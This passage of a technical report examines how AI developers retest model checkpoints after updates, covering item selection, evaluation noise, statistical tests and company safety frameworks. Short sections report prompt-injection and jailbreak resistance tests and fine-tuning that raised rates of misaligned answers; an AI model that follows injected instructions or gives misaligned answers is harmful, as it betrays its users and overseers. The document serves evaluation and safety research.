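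A random order is also an easy baseline to beat. A slice in which the old version failed every item cannot get worse, so putting those slices last should beat a random order and doesn't require running the new version. Muse and colleagues didn't test that rule, so it isn't clear how much of CASPER's advantage would remain against it.

The selection itself takes many runs. Testing four representatives from each of 52 slices takes 208 runs, or 42% of the evaluation, before the developer tests any slice in full. Testing one per slice takes only 52 runs, but the gain over a random order then falls to between 8% and 34%.

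CASPER also needs a history of past changes with full results to train its classifier. Muse and colleagues trained it on three of their four changes and tested it on the remaining one. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen worsened slice higher than a randomly chosen other slice (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUROC was 0.78 for the Claude update and 0.83 to 0.89 for the others. The other three changes all started from Devstral, which may explain why the classifier trained on them did less well on the Claude update. A developer's old records might therefore help least with the first updates to a new line of models.

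### Predicting which answers will go wrong

A negative flip is an item that the old model answered correctly and the new model gets wrong. If a developer could predict which items will flip, it could rerun only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tests possible predictors of negative flips on six benchmarks, using six pairs of successive open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters per model.

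Flips were common even where the overall score rose:

| Update | Benchmark | Change in score | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +8.2 points | 27.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | GSM8K (school maths) | +35.6 points | 4.9% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH (competition maths) | +1.8 points | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | HumanEval (short programs) | +6.1 points | 19.8% |

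Not every flip means that the model lost an ability. The models answered the multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, so some of the old correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling didn't cause these flips, but a slight change in the weights can still change an answer when the top two tokens are almost equally probable. The old Mistral model answered only 449 MATH questions correctly, so at most 449 of its answers could flip from correct to incorrect.

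A developer can calculate some warning signs from the old model alone, before running the new one. Of these, only the old model's confidence applies to every benchmark. Confidence is the probability the model gave its chosen option on multiple-choice questions, and the average log-probability of the tokens on written answers. Sheng and Lu tested whether low confidence identified which of the old model's correct answers flipped. The table gives the range of AUROC over the five updates between models of broadly similar ability.

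| Benchmark | AUROC of low confidence |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| GPQA (science, multiple choice) | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| GSM8K | 0.54 to 0.68 |
| MATH | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| HumanEval | 0.44 to 0.64 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.48 to 0.70 |

A developer could reasonably start with the least confident items on a multiple-choice test, although flips on those items are also the most likely to reflect lucky guesses by the old model. Sheng and Lu tested two other signals from the old model on multiple-choice questions. The gap between its scores for the top two options predicted flips about as well as confidence did, and a measure of how widely it spread its attention was generally worse. On programming tasks, confidence was often little better than chance. In the sixth update, from Llama 2 to the much stronger Llama 3, the relationship reversed on MMLU-Pro, where an AUROC of 0.30 means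 that confident answers were more likely to flip.

The remaining signals need the new model. Its confidence predicted flips best on multiple-choice questions, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. On the harder maths benchmark and on code, Sheng and Lu more often improved the prediction by also comparing the probabilities the old and new models assigned to the new answer. No signal was best for every task and update, and combining them rarely helped. A developer can calculate most of these signals only after paying for the new model's answers, so they could save grading costs, which matters if experts do the grading, but not the cost of running the evaluation.

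One signal could be cheaper because the new model doesn't have to write anything. It only calculates how probable it finds the answer that the old model gave. The drift is

Δ = NLL_new(y_old) − NLL_old(y_old),

where y_old is the old answer and NLL is the average negative log-probability per token. If the old model gave each token a probability of 0.9 and the new model gives each 0.7, the drift is 0.36 − 0.11 = 0.25. For an agent, this would also avoid setting up the files and tools that each task needs. Unfortunately, Sheng and Lu's main test shows only what the signal adds to the new model's confidence. On MATH it changed the AUROC by between −0.02 and +0.04. On HumanEval the change ranged from −0.16 to +0.30, but each update had only 10 to 17 flips there, too few to draw a conclusion.

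All these models are small by current standards, and Sheng and Lu left out explicit reasoning, so the flip rates may not apply to the newest models. The best signal depended on the task and the update, so relying on just one is risky.

### Searching for prompts that reveal a difference

In the experiment on C programs, the best strategies generated modification-revealing tests, inputs on which the old and new versions gave different outputs. A developer could do something similar with two checkpoints by generating many prompts, running both models on them and keeping the prompts on which their answers differ most. Differences should be easy to find, since almost any update changes the wording of some answers, but it is harder to tell which differences are for the worse.

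Sheng and Lu calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old and new models' probabilities for the answer options on MMLU-Pro. The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Among questions the old model had answered correctly, it separated those the new model got wrong from the rest almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00. That is unsurprising, because a large move away from a correct answer usually produces a wrong one. Among all questions, the AUROC for detecting these flips from correct to wrong dropped to between 0.67 and 0.77. A large divergence could also mean that the new model had corrected a mistake or replaced one wrong answer with another.

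The developer would therefore need a reference answer or a reliable grader for every new prompt, and each prompt requires two runs. But because such a search doesn't depend on the existing battery, it could find a regression in an area whose evaluation the developer had pruned.

### Using predicted scores to choose evaluations

The methods described so far choose individual items or prompts. To choose among whole evaluations, a developer could run a few, predict the other scores with BenchPress, the matrix-completion program from Microsoft, and then run the evaluations whose predictions look unreliable. The reliability program that Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained could identify those evaluations. Its inputs are how much the predictions from different methods differ, how many scores are known for that model and benchmark, and how closely that model and benchmark each correlate with others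 in the matrix. The median error was 2.51 points for the 40% of predictions that the program rated most reliable, 3.10 points for the top 60%, and 4.6 points for all of them.

Rerunning only the evaluations whose scores are hard to predict would let the developer skip those it can already estimate well. But the scores that are hard to predict are not necessarily the ones that have fallen. If an evaluation has many past results and there are several similar evaluations, it would look safe to skip even if the latest training had damaged the ability it measures.

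### How pruning weakens selection

A developer can't select an evaluation it has removed, and the common practice of dropping items that every model solves makes this worse. In most of CASPER's slices, the old version had either solved nearly every item or failed nearly every item. Performance can get worse mainly in the solved slices. If the developer had already pruned the items that earlier versions reliably solved, it would have removed many of the slices in which a regression could appear, and CASPER would rank only the slices that remained.

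Pruning also makes it harder to choose well among the remaining evaluations, because the selector has less data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the effect of losing data by hiding parts of their score matrix. In one experiment, for each benchmark in turn, they set aside half the known scores for testing and fit BenchPress using the other half. They then removed three quarters of the scores used for the fit. For a benchmark with 40 scores, they would test on 20 and compare a fit to the other 20 with a fit to only 5. Removing the scores increased the prediction error (p < 0.001). A developer who stops running an evaluation faces a similar problem when predicting its results from a few old scores.

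In another experiment, they kept the benchmark's own scores but hid every other benchmark that had a correlation of at least 0.85 with it. The error increased again (p < 0.001). A pruning rule based on correlation would treat those hidden benchmarks as redundant. But a sensible rule would keep at least one benchmark from each correlated group, so hiding all of them is harsher than most pruning. The p-values show that the increases were unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure how large the increases were.

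In two related tests, hiding three quarters of the scores that a benchmark shared with its closest neighbour had no clear effect on predictions of its results. Hiding all the other benchmarks in its category, such as every other maths test, had no clear effect either. Keeping one evaluation per subject may therefore not preserve the ones that best predict the rest. Predictions also depend on how many scores the developer has for the new model, and a smaller battery provides fewer.

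Near-duplicate benchmarks can be useful too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the most informative small set of cheap benchmarks and found one that included two editions of the same maths contest, which they attribute to averaging out noise. If a model solves 80% of the problems in a 30-problem contest, the standard error of its score is about 7.3 percentage points. With two such contests, it drops to about 5.2. A pruning rule that removed the second contest as a duplicate would leave the selector with a noisier score to predict from.

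Even without pruning, rerunning only selected items leaves gaps in the developer's records. CASPER starts from complete results for the old version, but after one selective update, the developer has only partial results for the version that will serve as the old one next time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* similarly notes that safety benchmarks measure a model at one moment, so they can't show by themselves how much an update changed it. To measure the next change, the developer must fill in the missing results for the current version or compare the next checkpoint with an older one that it tested in full. The second option avoids the extra runs, but it combines the effects of two updates, so an improvement in one could hide a regression in the other.

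## Telling a regression from chance variation

Even a developer with full results for two successive checkpoints has to work out whether a lower score means a worse model. That depends on how much the score varies by chance and how many items the developer ran, and pruning leaves fewer items.

### Where the variation comes from

A score can change for at least six reasons other than the model getting better or worse. Evaluators can remove one of them, random sampling, by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding).

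| Source | How it changes the score | At temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of outputs | The model draws different tokens on each run | Gone, except where rounding changes a token |
| Choice of items | Another equally good set of items would give another score | Remains |
| Judge | Another grader, or the same one on a second reading, gives another grade | Remains |
| Prompt | The same question in other words gets another answer | Remains |
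| Harness | The software presents items or extracts answers differently | Remains |
| Hardware | Rounding differs between machines, and agents run out of time or memory | Remains |

Setting the temperature to zero can do little to stop an agent's score from varying between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% even at temperature zero. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, two single runs of an unchanged agent would differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time.

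The remaining variation at temperature zero starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), identifies changes in server load, which change the batch size, as the main cause. In a small test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered one prompt in five batch settings. Four answers were identical, and the fifth diverged at token 58.

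These differences matter most for long answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, ran greedy decoding on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On AIME 2024, a maths contest, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the twelve combinations. On MATH500, which has many more problems, it was 1.04 points. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers reduced the standard deviations to 0 and 0.12 points.

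Engineers can make a model's output fully repeatable, at an average slowdown of about 34% according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Repeatability is useful for debugging, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) points out that regression suites commonly assume it. But it helps much less when comparing two checkpoints, because the new checkpoint has different weights and will break near-ties between tokens differently even on a deterministic server. Each checkpoint then gives the same answers on every run, including those it gets right or wrong by chance.

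Greedy decoding (temperature zero) can make scores less precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of true-or-false items on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance of those chances is 1/12. At temperature zero, each chance becomes 0 or 1, and the variance triples to 1/4. Averaging repeated answers could remove the sampling noise at the original temperature, but it can't reduce the larger variance at temperature zero.

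### Judges and machines

Estimates of how much the judge matters seem to conflict. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three language models graded 141 answers from a safety benchmark, and disagreement among them accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. Adding more answers does not shrink most of that variance, because a lenient judge is lenient on all of them. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise.

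Messing estimated how far the score might move if the evaluator switched judges, whereas Kaplan compared versions of a model using one judge throughout, so the judge's leniency applied to both versions and mostly cancelled. The same applies to a developer looking for regressions, as long as the judge stays the same. But if the provider updates the judge model between checkpoints, or the new checkpoint goes wrong in a way the judge can't recognise, judge error again affects the comparison.

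The hardware an evaluation runs on can change a score as much as a model update does. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that when Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six memory and processor settings, scores differed by 6 points between the strictest limits and no limits. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, but they did not measure the effect. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to recalibrate its limits for version 4.0.

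Kaplan saw the unmodified model's results differ by up to about 3 points between server instances, and therefore reran it in every session as a control. A developer who runs an evaluation only on the new checkpoint and compares the result with a stored score may be measuring the difference between two servers. Running both checkpoints side by side avoids this but doubles the number of runs, which cancels part of the saving from selective reruns.

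### Flaky tests in software

Software engineers have a milder version of this problem. Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes studied the test histories of 61 Java projects in *Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice* (2017). About 18% of test-suite runs failed, and 13% of those failures were flaky. Of the other failures, 74% came from bugs in the program and 26% from tests that were wrong or out of date.

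AI evaluations have wrong and outdated tests too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. A task that no model can pass won't cause a false alarm, because both checkpoints fail it, but it adds to the cost and can't reveal a regression.

Flakiness is far more common in AI evaluations than in software tests. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked small language models 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Llama 3 was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on 28% of them, and Qwen 2.5 on 14%. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested would have mixed results on about 37% of tasks over five attempts. Software engineers can repair or delete flaky tests, but deleting every item with mixed results from an AI evaluation would remove many of the items that respond most to a small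 change in ability.

### Comparing two checkpoints item by item

The best simple defence is to run both checkpoints on the same items and look at the items whose results differ. Suppose that the new checkpoint fails b items that the old one passed and passes c items that the old one failed, out of n. The score changes by (c − b)/n. If d = (b + c)/n is the share of items whose result differs, the standard error of the change is approximately

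√(d/n).

If a new checkpoint fails 45 items that the old one passed, and passes 30 that the old one failed, its score on a 500-item evaluation falls by 3 points. The share of items whose result changed, d, is 0.15, and the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points. The fall is 1.73 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. An unchanged model would show a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of items would give a standard error of about 2.9 points for models scoring near 70%, because it ignores that both checkpoints mostly fail the same items.

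The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a test of a given size will usually detect. If "usually" means 80% of the time, it is 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance and another 0.84 to get there in four cases out of five. With d = 0.15:

| Items | Standard error | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 points | 10.8 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points | 4.9 points |
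| 2,000 | 0.9 points | 2.4 points |

The assumed d is realistic for a small update. When Cacioli compared single greedy runs of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 16.5% of the items differed. Doubling d would raise the figures in the last column by about 40%. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so with d = 0.15 and one attempt per task, the smallest change it could reliably detect would be about 13 points.

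Pruning 500 items to a random 100 therefore more than doubles the minimum detectable change. Removing only items on which the two checkpoints agree would not make a regression harder to detect. If the developer had left out 250 such items in the example, the fall would be 6 points on 250 items instead of 3 points on 500, and the standard error would also double. But the developer has to know in advance which items won't change.

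Similar items provide less evidence than the same number of independent items. Miller found that the correct standard error for DROP, in which many questions share a passage of text, was three times the figure obtained by treating the questions as independent. Kaplan asked each safety question in six wordings and counted the six as one independent observation.

### Repeating the answers

Running each item several times reduces the noise from sampling, though not the noise from the choice of items. Miller's formula for the minimum detectable change separates the two:

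2.8 × √[(ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K)/n].

Here K is the number of answers per item from each model, σ²_A and σ²_B are the average sampling variances of the two models' answers, and ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from item to item. Miller works through a case with 198 items, σ² = 1/6 for both models and a correlation of 0.5 between their chances of success. Going from one answer to ten lowers the minimum detectable change from 12.9 points to 6.8. (Miller prints 13.2 and 7.5, but those use ω² = 1/9, and the stated assumptions give 1/12.)

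Averaging several answers per item can help more when comparing two versions of one model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The standard error from the choice of items was about a sixth of that from sampling answers, so averaging 36 answers per item would cut the total standard error to about a quarter. Wang got part of that benefit by averaging each item's results over five consecutive checkpoints, which raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. This requires no extra testing if the developer has already tested those checkpoints, but it would understate a regression that appeared only in the last one.

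Which noise matters also depends on what the developer wants to know. If the items are a sample of tasks meant to measure some ability, both the choice of items and the variation in the model's responses to each item matter. If the developer cares about those particular items, such as a fixed list of requests that the model must never fulfil, only the variation in responses matters.

A change that isn't statistically significant may still be real. After Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87% to 79%, but the test had only 35 requests, so the fall was within the noise. The minimum detectable change for this test ranged from 11 to 23 points across Kaplan's comparisons. The minimum was as low as 2.5 to 3.2 points on a larger set of questions about whether the model would seek resources it didn't need, when the model's reasoning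 was switched on.

Kaplan therefore reports how large a change the test could have missed. The method takes the 90% confidence interval for the change and finds the smallest range, centred on zero, that contains it. If a score falls by 1 point with a standard error of 1.7, the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.8, so the developer can say only that any change is probably smaller than 3.8 points. This bound is much more useful to report than "no significant regression".

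### Rare failures

The average score is nearly useless for detecting a serious failure that happens once in several hundred answers, so evaluators need to check whether the failure appears at all. If each answer independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n answers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Failure rate | 100 answers | 300 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 78% |
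| 0.1% | 10% | 26% |

Cutting such a test from 300 answers to 100 halves the chance of catching a failure that occurs at a rate of 0.5%. Even if none of the 300 answers fails, a failure rate of up to about 1% remains plausible. In practice the test is often weaker than these figures suggest, because failures tend to cluster on particular prompts, and 300 answers to ten prompts cover less than one answer to each of 300 prompts.

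A failure also doesn't show that the model has changed. Kaplan cites a study of nine open models in which training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07% to 0.68%. At those rates, 300 answers would include at least one misaligned answer 87% of the time after the training, but also 19% of the time before it. Smaller increases take far more data to detect. Kaplan asks whether a rise from 0.4% to 0.9% would be real. Detecting that rise 80% of the time would take about 4,000 independent answers from each version.

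### Why a duplicate can be worth keeping

A second noisy evaluation of the same skill, such as another edition of a maths contest, lowers the minimum detectable change, whereas an exact copy of a deterministic software test adds nothing because it always gives the same result as the original.

Suppose two evaluations measure exactly the same skill, and the change in each has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the average of the two changes has a standard error of 2/√2, or 1.4 points, and the minimum detectable change is 4.0 points. With only one evaluation, it is 5.6 points. A developer who drops one evaluation as redundant can therefore miss a 4-point regression that the pair would usually have caught. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, keeping both evaluations lowers the minimum detectable change only to 4.8 points.

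The developer could instead drop one evaluation and run the other twice. For closely related checkpoints, where sampling accounts for nearly all the noise, this is almost as precise as keeping both, and it costs about the same if the two evaluations are equally expensive. So removing a true duplicate saves money only if the developer accepts less precision or if the removed evaluation was the more expensive way to get the same precision.

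Two evaluations that look like duplicates may also stop agreeing, and repeating one can't make up for dropping the other. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its share of acceptable answers to self-interest questions was 1.2 points lower than after training on correct advice alone, well within the noise. With reasoning off, it was 30 points lower. A developer who had seen the two settings give similar results on earlier checkpoints might have kept only the test with reasoning on, and repeating it would not have revealed the 30-point drop.

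### False alarms across many evaluations

The statistical argument for pruning is that running fewer evaluations produces fewer false alarms. If performance has not changed and a developer tests each of 40 independent evaluations at the 5% level, there is an 87% chance that at least one will show a significant change. With 10 evaluations, the chance is 40%. Real evaluations are correlated, so the chance of at least one false alarm is usually lower, but the expected number of false alarms is still 2 with 40 evaluations and 0.5 with 10.

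Developers can correct for this without dropping any evaluations. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Holm's version flags every result that Bonferroni's does, and sometimes more. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, flagging results until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Both keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and flags the results with the k smallest p-values.

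With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.40, Holm's method flags two changes and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies either method to every pairwise comparison, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions and found that pairwise rankings held up only when the analysis both paired the questions and corrected for the number of comparisons.

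Corrections for multiple comparisons make real regressions harder to detect, so a smaller battery is modestly more sensitive. For a 500-item evaluation with d = 0.15, the minimum detectable change under Bonferroni's correction is 7.0 points in a battery of 40 and 6.3 in a battery of 10. A developer gains much more by spending the savings on repeated runs. Running each of 10 equally expensive evaluations four times costs the same as running 40 once, and if nearly all the noise comes from sampling, it cuts the minimum detectable change to about 3.2 points. This is a strong case for pruning if the 30 dropped evaluations would have moved with the other 10, but repeated runs can't detect a regression that would have appeared only in a dropped evaluation.

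A false alarm usually requires only a rerun, while a missed regression can reach users, so a strict correction on the first run seems misplaced. The developer could test all 40 evaluations at the ordinary 5% level and rerun only those that show a significant change. When nothing has changed, that means two reruns on average, and requiring a second significant result in the same direction brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. But both runs must then detect a real regression. If each does so 80% of the time, both will do so only 64% of the time, so the second run should be larger. It should also use new items where possible, because repeating the old ones can't correct for an unlucky choice of items.

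### The Reliable Change Index

A stable overall score can hide gains and losses that cancel. Cacioli looked for these with the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether one patient's improvement is larger than measurement error. Cacioli treats each item as the patient and works in four steps:

1. Ask each version every item ten times at temperature 0.7, and record the share of correct answers.
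2. Split the ten answers into halves at random, many times over, and measure how well the halves agree across items. This gives a reliability r.
3. Calculate each version's measurement error, SD × √(1 − r), where SD is the standard deviation of the shares across items. Combine the two versions' errors as √(error₁² + error₂²).
4. Divide each item's change by the combined error, and count the change as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

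From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points. The newer model did reliably better on about 11% of items and reliably worse on 10%, with no reliable change on the other 79%. It improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, and the subject that got worse was law.

Cacioli also checked how well a single greedy run of each Llama version would have found the changed items. These runs missed 179 of the 425 items (42%) that had changed according to the index. Of the 329 items they flagged, 83 showed no reliable change. The negative flips that Sheng and Lu tried to predict came from single runs like these, so probably some of them were due to chance and some real declines went uncounted.

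The index also has a weakness, because it applies the same measurement error to every item. For the Llama pair, a difference of two answers in ten is enough to count as a change. If both versions answer an item correctly half the time, a difference at least that large would appear by chance in about 50% of comparisons. Most of the reported changes are too big for this to explain, since about 70% of the changed Llama items moved by at least four answers in ten. But when Cacioli shuffled the version labels to estimate how many items would seem to get worse by chance, the number of Qwen items that got worse was within the expected range. The number for Llama was above it, although the paper gives two different totals for changed Llama items, 426 and 591.

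Developers should therefore trust the index more for groups of items than for single ones. It needs fewer repetitions than Cacioli used, since three answers per item were enough for a reliability of 0.90. Even so, a developer has to run each item three times instead of once, and has to do this for both versions unless it has kept the old version's repeated answers.

### Stopping early

Sequential testing saves runs by checking the data as they arrive and stopping once the result is clear. A developer can't apply the ordinary 5% test after every batch, because each look is another chance of a false alarm. Five evenly spaced looks raise the false-alarm rate to about 14%.

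A valid method sets its stopping rules in advance. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test is the classic example, and it works well for comparing two checkpoints. If nothing has changed, an item whose result differs is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. If the score has truly fallen by 4.5 points and d is 0.15, about 65% of the differing items will be losses. The developer runs the items in random order and keeps a running total, adding ln(0.65/0.5) = 0.26 for each loss and subtracting 0.36 for each gain. Testing stops when the total rises above 2.77, which indicates a regression, or falls below −1.56, which indicates there is probably no regression of that size.

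These limits give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the 4.5-point fall. The test needs about 190 items on average if nothing has changed and about 280 if the score has fallen by 4.5 points. A fixed test with the same error rates needs about 440.

The saving disappears when the developer wants to detect smaller changes. For a fall of 2 points, the sequential test would need roughly five times as many items, more than most evaluations have. Ling and colleagues likewise note in their survey that close models may need almost the full benchmark. Successive checkpoints are often close, so early stopping is most useful for catching large regressions quickly.

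Testing in stages can also take longer than running every item at once, because each stage has to wait for the previous one to finish. It is a poor fit for a developer who is short of time before a release, but a better one for agentic evaluations where each attempt costs several dollars. Stopping early leaves the same kind of gaps in the developer's records as selective reruns do.

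## What AI developers rerun, retire and have missed

AI companies publish some of their rules for retesting a model after an update, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of regressions that reached users. The rules mostly concern dangerous capabilities, so they call for retesting when a model may have become stronger, but nearly all the regressions were other kinds of problems.

### What triggers a full set of safety evaluations

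Anthropic used to rely on numerical thresholds to decide when a model needed a comprehensive assessment. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, required one for any model "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. This meant a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. Six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, met neither condition relative to Claude Opus 4. The policy therefore required no further testing, but Anthropic ran a set of evaluations anyway.

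The six-month interval was originally three months. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late, and its own history of the policy explains that it then doubled the interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. When full runs are frequent, a hurried team may fail to bring out what a model can do and so underestimate a dangerous capability.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, has no such number. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it separately analyses a newly released model if the model is "significantly more capable" than every model covered by its published risk analyses. It also analyses an internal model within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or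 automated research. Anthropic decides what counts as significant. These rules cover published risk analysis and don't limit testing, and Anthropic still issues system cards when it releases new models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar trigger. It applies to any deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. Every covered model goes through a suite of automated "scalable evaluations". If the results are unclear, an internal advisory group can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study. OpenAI adopted this approach partly because it was releasing models more often.

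OpenAI's framework covers small updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is somewhat circular, because a developer can't discover an unexpected increase without testing for it. OpenAI also normally requires no extra safety measures for its fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model below its High threshold, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain. That is reasonable for compression, which rarely makes a model more dangerous, but riskier for fine-tuning, which can add new skills. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework after GPT-6 Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

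In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By February 2025 the company had dropped those figures and said it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that showed signs of an exceptional jump in capability. Its core tests are early-warning evaluations, meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, at which it could cause severe harm without further safeguards. For some domains, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added another set of levels, which Google DeepMind (2025) calls Tracked Capability Levels.

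The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes the clearest distinction between full and light testing. Companies that sign it agree to a full risk assessment before they put a model with systemic risk on the market. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they repeat the full process before updating the report they file on the model, and run "lighter-touch model evaluations at appropriate trigger points". The developer can define those points by time, training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model.

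Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, trigger points "may include" the release of an updated model or a reason to think that a model's risks have materially changed. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

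To count as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code, a model must, among other things, score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. If a developer takes that to mean no statistically significant rise, a less sensitive test makes the exemption easier to get. With 100 items, 15% of which give different results for the two models, the developer would miss a true five-point rise about three times out of four.

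Some companies do not commit to an evaluation schedule. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts twelve company policies that describe safeguards for deployment but only nine that address how often to evaluate.

In all these frameworks, a company uses a light check, or its own expectations, to decide whether a fuller one is necessary. This form of selection can fail if the light check is not sensitive enough, and the companies leave themselves free to decide what that check contains. A larger gap is that the triggers mainly depend on a rise in capability, so a model that starts refusing harmless medical questions would probably set off none of them, although a serious incident could prompt a new assessment under the EU Code.

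Developers often test more than their frameworks require. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it published a separate safety report. It ran the safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the model that way. It ran the capability evaluations at the highest setting to find the upper limit. Both choices are sensible, but they leave safety untested at higher settings and capability untested at lower ones. Kaplan's fine-tuned model got much worse only with reasoning off, and another model could get worse only with reasoning on.

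### Why evaluations disappear from system cards

Developers usually retire an evaluation because models have saturated it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company dropped "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", two prompt injection tests that recent models had saturated. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. OpenAI now uses attacks written by GPT-Red, an automated attacker. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, and 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions. With scores this high, the new tests may soon be candidates for retirement too.

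Dropping the two older tests looks fairly safe, because OpenAI also reported results on 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, an outside testing company, and these were far from saturated. An attacker succeeded within 15 attempts at a scenario an estimated 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. These newer attacks would probably reveal a general loss of resistance, but they might miss a weakness limited to data from connected services, depending on how well they cover that case.

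#### Replacing easy tests with hard ones

OpenAI had earlier introduced its Production Benchmarks because its "Standard" tests of harmful requests had become relatively saturated. It built them around difficult conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well, which makes them good for measuring progress but harder to use for finding regressions.

Suppose an old and a new model each fail 500 of 10,000 conversations, and 250 of the failures are the same. The old model would pass 0% of a test made only from its own failures, and the new one would pass 50%. The new model is no safer overall, but the test leaves out the 250 conversations that only the new model fails. OpenAI acknowledges part of this effect in its tests of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training). It expected earlier models to score badly because the prompts came from attacks designed to defeat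 those models.

The bias is probably smaller for the Production Benchmarks, because they predate both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and neither model produced the failures. The bias would be strongest in the first comparison after a developer replaces a test. Keeping a random sample of ordinary conversations alongside the difficult ones would avoid the problem, though the sample would have to be large to detect rare failures.

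#### Poor validity

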